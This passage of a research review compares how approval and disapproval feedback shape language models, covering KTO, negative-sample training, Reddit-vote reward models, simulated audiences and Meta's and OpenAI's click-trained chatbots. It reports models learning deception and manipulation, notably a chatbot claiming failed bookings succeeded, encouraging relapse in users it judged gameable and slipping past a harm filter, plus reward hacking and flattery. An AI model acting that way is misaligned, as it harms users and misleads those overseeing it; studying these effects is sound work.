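For each labelled reply, KTO calculates how much more likely the reply has become since training began:

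r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. KTO compares r with a reference point z₀, which is the average of the same quantity over the model's own replies and so measures how far the model has drifted overall. The value of a reply is then

- desirable: v = λ_D · σ( β (r − z₀) )
- undesirable: v = λ_U · σ( β (z₀ − r) )

The loss is λ_D − v or λ_U − v, so training raises v. The value v rises when an approved reply becomes more likely than the overall drift would explain, or when a disapproved reply becomes less likely. If the model made approved replies more likely in a crude way, z₀ would rise too and cancel the gain. The parameter β sets how quickly v levels off. Because σ is flat at both ends, replies with a very high or very low r hardly affect training. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects the model from mislabelled examples, such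 as a thumbs-down pressed by mistake, but can also make it skip useful examples that are hard to learn.

The weights λ_D and λ_U do the job of w in the earlier example. Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best to keep

(λ_D × number of desirable replies) / (λ_U × number of undesirable replies)

between 1 and 1.5. If users leave 900 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, and λ_D is 1, then λ_U should be between 6 and 9. Each thumbs-down counts for more only because there are fewer of them. The three invented replies about route 9 received 140 upvotes and 65 downvotes in total, so the rule would give a downvote the weight of about 1.4 to 2.2 upvotes. With a net score that used those weights, the flattering reply would still come first, since the measured one needs a weight above 4.

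To test unbalanced labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B after discarding up to 90% of the desirable replies. When they discarded 90%, they raised the weight λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. GPT-4 then compared the model's replies with ones from the original data. The KTO model still did better than one trained on complete pairs with DPO, a standard method for learning from pairwise choices. Unbalanced labels may therefore do little harm if the weights compensate for them. But Meta's heart button records no disapproval, and changing λ_U can't compensate for having no undesirable examples.

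When the labels are balanced, unequal weights can hurt performance. The table gives the scores of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, after KTO training with λ_U fixed at 1.

| λ_D | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 58.1 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that developers who mainly want to prevent toxic replies may do better by giving more weight to undesirable examples. A test of this would be the most relevant comparison with forums, but they don't report one.

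### Learning from either sign

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, designed a method at Google DeepMind that works with whichever labels are available. It maximizes

α · (average log π of accepted replies) − (1 − α) · (average log π of rejected replies) − β · drift

The model learns only from accepted replies when α = 1, as in the simple method above, and only from rejected replies when α = 0.

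Their derivation starts from a target in which each reply's new share is proportional to its old share times the probability that people approve of it. To learn from rejections, the method replaces that probability with one minus the probability of disapproval, which gives the same target only if every reader votes. If the measured, flattering and polarising replies about route 9 start with equal shares, their target shares are 21%, 36% and 43% with approvals alone, and 34%, 34% and 32% with disapprovals alone. Disapprovals barely change the shares because at most 5% of readers object to any of the three replies.

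Training on rejected replies requires the drift penalty, though training on accepted replies can work without it. Without the penalty, training can keep lowering a rejected reply's probability without limit, as described earlier for stored ratings. Abdolmaleki and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0 for acceptance only, 0.5 for both and 2 for rejection only. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, training on rejections without the penalty could quickly ruin the model.

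They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts from chatbot users. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the top two counted as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. The model could learn from either label alone but learned fastest from both. With both labels, it was also the quickest to hack the reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, and partway through training GPT-4 began to prefer the trained model's replies less often.

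The benefit of disapproval was largest in an experiment with a robot arm that stacks objects. A model that imitated all the recorded attempts earned an average reward of 24, and one that learned only from accepted moves earned 27. Adding rejected moves to imitation raised the reward to 77, and combining imitation with both accepted and rejected moves raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had arranged the data to contain many bad attempts and few labelled good ones, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about chatbots.

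### Right and wrong answers in mathematics

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran the cleanest comparison of positive and negative feedback. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a program marked each final answer right or wrong. One copy learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones.

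They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also depends on how varied the attempts are, because a model that makes the same mistake 256 times gains nothing from the extra attempts. The table gives both in percent for two sets of problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
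| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, equal weight (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model that never received approval became about as accurate as the others. Training with approval alone also raised accuracy, but the resulting model could not solve some MATH problems that the starting model could solve within 256 attempts. The AIME figures are less reliable because that competition has only 30 problems, so scores of 53.3% and 43.3% mean 16 and 13 problems solved.

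When every reply has a rating, training on approval only and training on disapproval only should, in theory, move the model in the same direction on average. Both raised accuracy in these experiments, but they produced different models, because each actual update uses only a few replies and the differences add up over a long run. The thumbs-down button can therefore matter even when every reply is rated.

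*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found weaker results for disapproval alone. It matched training on both approval and disapproval at 32 attempts on only one model, a mathematics model like Zhu's. Training on either sign alone reduced the ability of a second model, which had already learned to reason from another model's answers. The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, began to guess answers without working them out when trained on approval alone, and its output eventually turned into garbled characters when trained on disapproval alone.

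### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain the loss of variety by looking at a single word choice. The model scores each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. If it picks a word with probability p and gets approval, that word's score rises in proportion to p(1 − p), and every other word's score falls in proportion to p times its own probability. Disapproval lowers the chosen word's score and raises the others by the same amounts.

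Suppose the chatbot is about to judge the letter to the council, and the next word after "Your letter is" has a 60% chance of being "perfect", a 30% chance of being "excellent" and a 10% chance of being "unclear". The chatbot writes "perfect". The table shows one update with a step size of 1.

| Next word | Before | After approval | After disapproval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| perfect | 60% | 69% | 50% |
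| excellent | 30% | 23% | 38% |
| unclear | 10% | 8% | 11% |

Approving one response takes probability from both alternatives, even if one of them was just as good. Repeated approval leaves the model using only a few phrases. Disapproval spreads probability over the alternatives, mostly to those that were already likely. Here nearly all of it goes to "excellent", so a thumbs-down on one compliment mainly produces another compliment. The user would have to reject "excellent" as well before "unclear" became much more likely. This is another reason to doubt that a thumbs-down button stops flattery, at least in a model that already flatters a lot.

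An approval-only model also spends much of its training on problems it can already solve, because those supply most of the right answers. Decugis and colleagues found that models solved the widest range of programming problems when training concentrated on those the model got right 25% to 40% of the time. Some of the narrowing that Zhu and colleagues saw may therefore come from the choice of problems rather than the sign of the feedback. Decugis and colleagues also warn against treating random word choice as a sign of variety, because across their runs, models with more random word choice tended to produce less varied output.

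They offer an explanation for why too much disapproval can ruin a model. Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters, rescales the steps. As a result, when training makes a bad word less likely, words the model almost never uses get as large a push as the others, although in theory they should gain almost nothing. After enough one-sided updates, these words begin to appear in the text, which may be how the garbled characters arose in Tang's experiment.

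The kind of answer that is rejected also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. By analogy, a thumbs-down on a good answer with one false claim might teach a model more than a thumbs-down on nonsense, provided the training method can isolate the false claim.

### Medical questions without a single right answer

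A program can rarely check whether a chatbot's reply is correct. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by training Qwen3-8B at Baidu on patients' questions to doctors. The reward combined the reply's format, its similarity to a reference answer and an AI judge's opinion of the reasoning. Of the four replies to each question, those with at least the average reward counted as positive and the rest as negative.

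The table shows three scores between 0 and 1 on two sets of questions. RJUA covers urology and CMD covers medicine in general.

| Questions | Training | Words shared with the reference | Relevance to the reference | AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RJUA | Positive only | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.738 |
| RJUA | Negative only | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.702 |
| RJUA | Both | 0.312 | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| CMD | Positive only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
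| CMD | Negative only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |
| CMD | Both | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |

On the general questions, the AI judge strongly preferred the model trained on approval alone, although that model's answers were furthest from the reference answers. Zeng and colleagues conclude that approval improves quality but narrows the range of replies, and that the model tends to copy the style of approved replies. Training on approval alone may instead have taught the model to write answers that AI judges rate highly, since an AI judge also supplied part of the reward. The model would then resemble a chatbot that pleases its raters while its advice gets worse, but we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

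### How much weight disapproval should get

Most of these studies got their best results when disapproval counted for more than approval. The ratio was ten to one for Zhu and colleagues, about five to one for Zeng and colleagues, and two to one for Tang and colleagues. Decugis and colleagues weighted failures two to three times as heavily as successes in a model with 7 billion parameters, but only 1.25 times as heavily in one with 32 billion.

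The exact ratios deserve little trust. Zeng and colleagues tested a five-to-one ratio of negative to positive weight in two ways, by raising the negative weight and by lowering the positive one. Both versions did very well on the urology questions. On the general questions, they scored 0.793 and 0.754 for relevance, while a ten-to-one ratio scored 0.808.

KTO's rule instead gives approval slightly more total weight than disapproval. One likely reason is that KTO uses stored replies, which other models or people may have written, so an approved reply can contain something new to the model. In the other experiments, the model learned from its own replies, so approval could only reinforce what it already did. Users' ratings of a chatbot's replies are an intermediate case, because an earlier version of the model wrote those replies.

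Too much disapproval can also cause problems. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a simple remedy of randomly discarding negative examples until they no longer outnumber the positive ones.

### Length, phrasing and flattery

Length is the only feature of style that several of these studies measured. Tang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both found that training on approval alone made replies shorter, while training on disapproval alone made them longer. They suggest that approval favors the quickest route to a right answer, while disapproval removes mistakes without encouraging brevity. If so, the result may not hold for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users. People who like long, thorough-looking answers would give them a thumbs-up, and approval-only training would then make replies longer.

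KTO trains on both approval and disapproval, and its effect on length seems to depend on the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO kept replies at about the same length, while DPO without earlier fine-tuning made models ramble. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), KTO shortened the average reply from 1,254 tokens (words or parts of words) to 516 in a model with only basic fine-tuning, but only from 580 to 535 in a model already trained to follow instructions.

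Tang and colleagues also counted how many short phrases in each answer had appeared in earlier correct answers. The model trained only on approval reused such phrases the most, and the model trained only on disapproval wrote the most new ones. This is the best evidence here that positive and negative feedback affect a model's writing differently, though it covers only solutions to mathematics problems.

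Models trained without disapproval repeated themselves more, whereas replies covered a wider range of topics after the discussion forum that Khern-am-nuai and colleagues studied removed its downvote. The comparison is loose, because a thread has many authors who can each add something different, while all of a model's responses come from one system.

None of these experiments separately measured hedging, politeness or flattery. The closest measure is in the study by Zeng and colleagues, whose scoring guide for AI judges gives 10% of the mark to clear expression and empathy. They report only the total score, so their results don't show whether approval or disapproval made the replies kinder.

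In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) predicts that training on disapproval should produce less flattery and shorter, denser replies, but he reports no new experiments. He argues that asking people "which reply is better?" invites them to reward agreement, while asking "what is wrong with this reply?" leads them to specific errors. Results so far point the other way on length. His argument about flattery also assumes that people reject replies for being wrong, not for contradicting them. Cheng accepts that an appropriate tone may be hard to teach through prohibitions alone.

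Researchers could measure such habits with existing methods. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies a single turn of phrase, antithesis, by giving reward models two versions of a sentence, one with it and one without, and checking whether the rewards still differ after controlling for how positive each version sounds. Researchers could run the same test with compliments on two reward models, one trained on thumbs-up alone and the other on both thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Comparing the results would show whether thumbs-down feedback makes flattery less rewarding.

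## Models trained to win votes from real or simulated audiences

Some researchers have trained models on forum votes or on votes from simulated audiences, whereas the models in the previous section learned mostly from answer checkers and AI judges. Reward models trained on Reddit votes score informative replies higher than bland ones, but assistants trained on those votes have done poorly. Models that competed for simulated approval became somewhat more populist and, in most tests, made up more numbers. Letting simulated users give a thumbs-down didn't prevent such problems, because they also gave it to replies that honestly delivered bad news.

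### From a score to a preference

A raw score is a poor reward because it depends on how many people saw the comment. A weak joke in a subreddit with a million members can outscore an excellent answer in one with a thousand. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore compared only replies to the same post or comment. Because early replies collected more votes, the researchers paired only replies posted within an hour of each other. They also required a minimum gap in score. They built about 41 million such pairs from Reddit comments of 2011 and 2012 and trained a model, DialogRPT, to rate the higher-scoring reply higher. They used the same pairwise training formula that developers use for annotators' choices.

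Stanford NLP's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* has 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, such as r/askbaking and r/legaladvice. It handles timing differently, including a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose one answer is posted at 9 a.m. and reaches a score of 40, and another is posted at noon. If the noon answer reaches 60 despite its late start, it counts as preferred. If it reaches only 25, the pair is left out, because the later answer may simply have had fewer readers. (One line in the dataset's description states this rule backwards, and *Data Checklist* (2024) repeats the error.) Since the preferred comment is always the later one, a reward model might learn to favor signs of lateness, such as remarks about earlier answers. Neither timing rule corrects for the further upvotes that a high public score attracts.

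Both datasets record upvotes minus downvotes, so downvotes lower a reply's score but can't be counted separately. Including the point that every Reddit comment starts with, the hypothetical polarising reply from earlier (60 upvotes and 50 downvotes) would score 11, below the measured reply's 26.

DialogRPT and SHP differ more in how they treat comments that readers disliked overall. DialogRPT can use them as the worse reply in a pair but never as the better one. SHP leaves out every comment with a score below 2, so a reward model trained on it never learns from comments that readers rejected. SHP would exclude the careful comment in favor of the bus cuts, which got 20 upvotes and 25 downvotes in a like-minded subreddit and would score −4. Stanford NLP also advises against using the dataset to reduce harm, because it contains too little toxic writing for a model to learn to recognize it.

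An early Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), used a formula for answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer.

An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with 63 scores 6, so each further point takes about twice as many votes. Every answer with a negative total gets −1, whether the total is −1 or −40. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) counted only about 680 such answers in a sample of about 20,000 from Stack Exchange.

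None of these projects compared a reward model trained on upvotes alone with one trained on both upvotes and downvotes. The Reddit datasets don't allow that comparison because they record only each comment's net score.

### What the voters reward

Gao and colleagues gave DialogRPT several possible replies to "I love NLP!" (NLP is natural language processing). It predicted a vote score of 0.17 for "Me too!", 0.30 for a reply that gave a reason for agreeing, and 0.61 for one that offered a free textbook. Removing the link to the textbook lowered the score only slightly, so the link alone did not explain the high score.

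They also found that "we", "our" and "everyone" were more common in high-scoring replies, and "lol", "wow", "maybe" and "though" in low-scoring ones. The first group resembles the collective rhetoric that dominates the civic score in the Reddit study by Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues. The low scores for "maybe" and "though" suggest that voters don't reward hedging. But these are simple averages over all of Reddit, and a word can score badly because of the comments it tends to appear in.

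DialogRPT picked the higher-scoring of two replies 68% of the time, compared with 53% for a rule based only on length. Length matters more in SHP, where *Data Checklist* found that it carries some but not all of the information about which comment won.

People who rate chatbots also prefer longer replies. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length influenced people's ratings of AI replies more than any other feature, although the survey of their priorities did not include it. About 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed reply, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Singhal (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in three settings. Longer replies are therefore the safest prediction about chatbot style to draw from forum votes. These findings also make it less likely that training on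 users' clicks would produce the short replies that approval-only models gave in mathematics and medicine.

It is less certain that training on votes would make models more polite. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of human choices between AI replies. Votes from public "arenas", where anyone can compare two models, did not favor politer replies, while the other collections did.

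### Do votes make a good assistant?

Votes from a crowd are an imperfect guide to what one person wants in a conversation. Gao and colleagues asked people to choose between the two replies in each of 1,000 machine-written pairs. DialogRPT's combined predictions of votes and follow-up comments agreed with their choices 63% of the time. Adding a separate score for how human a reply sounded raised this to 79%. In the best combination, replies likely to draw many direct responses scored lower, apparently because people disliked replies aimed at a broad audience. A question such as "Can anyone recommend a review paper?" works on a forum but is odd in a private chat. *Proto* (2021) describes a later chatbot that used DialogRPT's score for sounding human but not its vote predictions.

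The clearest negative result comes from *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compared sources of human preferences at various budgets. Models trained on SHP stopped improving or got worse as the budget grew, and fell below the untrained model in every model family. Models trained on HelpSteer3, in which annotators compare assistant replies under explicit guidelines, improved steadily. The SHP models also varied most in the length of their replies. The paper's explanation is that scores reflect visibility, humor and community norms as well as helpfulness.

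Votes may not be the main cause, though. SHP contains Reddit comments written by people and HelpSteer3 contains assistant replies, so the two differ in their text as well as their judges. The same problem affects *Axiomatic Preference Modeling*, where a reward model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes gave AI answers that drew on relevant evidence lower scores than irrelevant answers to related questions. The model was trained on human answers, so it may have misjudged the AI answers because their style was unfamiliar.

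Researchers still use SHP. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained models on data from four of its subreddits and scored their answers with SteamSHP, a reward model trained partly on SHP. A high score therefore mainly means that Reddit voters would probably have liked the answer.

*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) comes closer to an upvote-only forum because its only signal was likes. A model trained on the most-liked comments wrote comments with a predicted engagement of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for a copy trained on random comments. A model that accepted climate change had a higher predicted engagement (3.23) than one trained to deny it (1.91), so approval didn't simply favor the more extreme side.

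### Competing for simulated buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. They based each text on a real product description, candidate biography or news article and instructed the model to stay faithful to it. The model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who each chose one.

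The first training method trained the model only on the version that most of the audience preferred. The second also trained it to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions. GPT-4o then checked texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each task. The table shows the percentage it flagged.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, plus comments | Llama before | Llama, winners only | Llama, plus comments |
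| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populism | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Elections: added numbers | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Social media: added numbers | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The gains in approval were modest. Qwen won up to 57.5% of social media contests against its untrained version, and Llama won about 56% of sales contests and up to 55% of election contests against its own. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved.

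The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populism. Relative increases also exaggerate changes in rare events. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation, for example, was from about nine pitches to fifteen.

The disinformation check counts any number that isn't in the source text as disinformation, so it would flag a true figure from elsewhere and miss a false claim without numbers. The populism check searches for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which are fairly close to the "we vs. them" writing in the Reddit study.

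El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and place. Populism again rose, by 19% on average, and misrepresentation rose by 18%. Added numbers in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The rise in populism is therefore the most reliable result. It still lacks a useful control, a copy of the model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the rise comes from training to win votes and how much from further training of any kind.

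The audience could not reject both messages, and the training made no separate use of the losing one. The simulated people's comments could include criticism, but the model only learned to predict it and was not penalized for drawing more of it. Flagged content was more common with the comments than without them in six of the ten comparisons, less common in three and equally common in one.

The result fits the prediction that approval alone favors divisive writing, although the Reddit study contradicted that prediction. No audience had a dislike button, so the result doesn't show whether having one would have kept the speeches calmer.

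### Simulated users with a thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained on disapproval as well as approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In their experiments, a language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up, the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the remaining seven-eighths as no feedback. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these labels with KTO, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

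The chatbot soon learned to please users in ways that harmed them. It encouraged people who wanted approval for gambling or drug use, and it agreed with political views, even extreme ones. In another task, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the chatbot badly if it told them. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

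The thumbs-down made honesty costly here, much as downvotes make dissent costly in a like-minded subreddit.

In early experiments, Williams and colleagues had trained only on the best-rated conversations, without any thumbs-down. These models ended up behaving like the later ones, but learned more slowly and less reliably. This is the closest any study in this section comes to removing the thumbs-down button. The result fits the prediction that disapproval does little to reduce flattery, and even suggests that disapproval can help models learn flattery faster. However, the two versions also used different training algorithms, and the paper gives no figures for the comparison.

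#### Flattering only those who reward it

In the therapy task, most real users would probably not reward the chatbot for encouraging relapse, so Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful validation. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It encouraged a man to go back to drugs when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, but offered him other ways to cope when his profile described him as open to them.

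The chatbot learned to tell gameable users from others even when the only difference was a preference for red over blue rather than a character trait. In another version, half of the users were gameable and everyone began with the same kinds of message, so the chatbot had to identify the gameable users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

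The earlier formula for the trained model's new shares predicts this. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found similar targeting when a model could see users' traits. It contrasts this with training in which what users want is hidden, where theory predicts that the model will optimize for an average user, leading to lower standards for everyone. Hiding users' traits may therefore spread flattery across all users instead of removing it.

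#### Safeguards

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but this did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on some standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed this behavior anyway. Offline benchmarks similarly looked good before the GPT-4o update that RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* discusses.

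The second safeguard, which used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, was more useful. It often reduced harmful behavior, but the chatbot could still become harmful by learning from borderline conversations that weren't removed. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead nudged users away from booking, which was harder for GPT-4o-mini to detect.

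One version of the review used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. This added disapproval from a source other than the user, as a moderator does on a forum. This version was not clearly better than the others, probably because the reviewer could only reject conversations whose problems it detected.

### How closely simulated voters resemble people

The best evidence for simulated audiences comes from El and Zou, who showed real people pairs of sales pitches written by Llama before and after training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated buyers' 55.9%. The statistical test treats the choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than it looks. It also covers only sales, and nobody checked whether real voters prefer the more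 populist speeches.

The match may not extend further. One model played all the simulated people, and their biographies were odd. Some were of film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Real readers may also know that a number is wrong and penalize the post for it, as El and Zou acknowledge.

Simulated users differ more from real users over a whole conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic from their first response onwards. In conversations with real users, the user and the model each became more sycophantic in response to the other. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at its next turn. Training on simulated conversations could therefore miss the escalation that occurs with real users.

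Users who don't give feedback are also hard to simulate. Williams and colleagues selected the highest and lowest ratings because models were "very bad" at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally. The silent users in their simulation are therefore those with middling ratings, so their silence is much less ambiguous than that of real users.

AI audiences don't simply reward hostility. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that toxic accounts on a social network of AI agents got slightly more engagement than others, but 80% of those toxic accounts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts. This resembles the result from the Japanese question-and-answer site, where the more toxic answers earned fewer likes overall.

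Simulations therefore give good evidence of what a model learns from a given pattern of approval, but they don't reliably show how common that pattern is among real people. How common it is matters less for manipulation, because the 2% result shows that a few such users are enough. It still matters for general style, which depends on the average user.

### Approval from people who disagree

On Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to misleading posts, people rate both AI and human notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. To reach "helpful" status, a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that only 1.1% of AI notes received "not helpful" status, against 4.1% of human ones. Fewer AI notes reached "helpful" status too, at 13% against 18%, partly because they appeared later and collected fewer ratings,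 a timing problem that also affects Reddit scores.

X also has an AI system that drafts notes and lets contributors rate them and suggest changes. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), the system replaces a note more readily once raters have found it unhelpful. The raters' disapproval does not directly change the model.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training models on a reward that predicts how different kinds of users would rate a note. Such a reward could discourage divisive replies even without downvotes. Suppose half of the readers oppose the cuts to route 9 and half support them. The polarising reply's 60 upvotes per 1,000 readers might be 115 per 1,000 among opponents and 5 among supporters. If the reward is the lower of the two rates, the polarising reply gets 5 and the measured one, which both sides like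 about equally, gets about 30. But a chatbot that praises whatever view each user holds could get 50 from both sides and would still score highest.

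## Chatbots in use that were trained on user clicks

Companies have also trained chatbots on real users' clicks. Meta trained one chatbot on approval alone, and it became more cheerful and asked fewer questions. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of a GPT-4o update, and the updated model became so flattering that the company withdrew it. A second team at Meta tried several kinds of click on its character chatbots and decided not to use any of them as a direct reward. Neither company reports training one copy of a model with thumbs-down ratings and another without them, so the three cases provide only limited evidence about the effect of the thumbs-down.

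### Hearts at Meta

Meta's users could leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Han and colleagues checked how each related to retention, measured by whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after the first visit. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher. A ten-point higher share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a ten-point higher share of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds, so thumbs-down was about as closely related to retention as hearts were. The team still trained on hearts alone, partly because hearts tended to go to encouraging replies, so the choice of signal already favored a warm tone.

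The reward model predicted hearts well at first. Han and colleagues used it to score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to get more hearts. A chatbot that trains on the score can find replies that score well for the wrong reasons.

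They then trained three copies of the same model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each copy received at least a million prompts. The table uses a baseline rate of 0.1%, as Han and colleagues do in their calculations.

| Measure | No hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
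| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the lower weight runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies, and for the higher weight from 187 to 374. These intervals assume that every prompt is independent, but one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is larger. The gain at the higher weight would probably still be statistically significant after correcting for this, but the gain at the lower weight might not be.

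The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' pairwise choices. Han and colleagues describe the losses as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a pairwise reward is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the score gaps into preference rates, which are easier to interpret. If the gap were the same for every prompt, annotators would prefer the copy with weight 0.1 to the baseline 48% of the time, and the copy with weight 0.3 about 44% of the time.

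Unsafe replies became slightly more common with hearts, but the increase was no larger at the higher weight than at the lower one. This weakly supports the fourth prediction, that approval-only training makes models worse at justified refusals. The separate safety reward worked against any such effect. Han and colleagues relied on that reward because their attempt to filter unsafe examples out of the heart data had made little difference.

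The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Length hardly changed, rising by 1% at the lower weight and falling by 2% at the higher one. We would expect longer replies based on forum votes, but the team had made sure beforehand that the reward model's scores depended little on length.

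The copy with the higher weight also overused farewells. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, though the farewells may not have caused them. When a user typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye, and it did so again after each later message. In another example, a chatbot trained on hearts answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been.

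Farewells explain little of the gain in hearts, though. The share of replies with "bye" rose by about 2.1 percentage points between the baseline and the higher weight. If those replies still earned twice the usual number of hearts, the increase would raise the total by about 2%, but the actual gain was 28%. Most of it probably came from the replies' general warmth.

Both copies trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. This includes the copy in which Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking. The drop fits the fourth prediction too, since people seldom reward questions. An adviser might need to ask the letter-writer which councillor will read the letter, but few users would give that question a heart. However, some of the lost questions were of the "How can I help you further?" kind, which users don't need.

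Han and colleagues don't report tests of sycophancy or accuracy for the three copies. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it gave little reward for accuracy. They considered the reward model useful only for tone and style. They also suggest fixing the farewells by rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye would still earn a reward at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.

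### GPT-4o and its thumbs-down

OpenAI released its update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce this behavior and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

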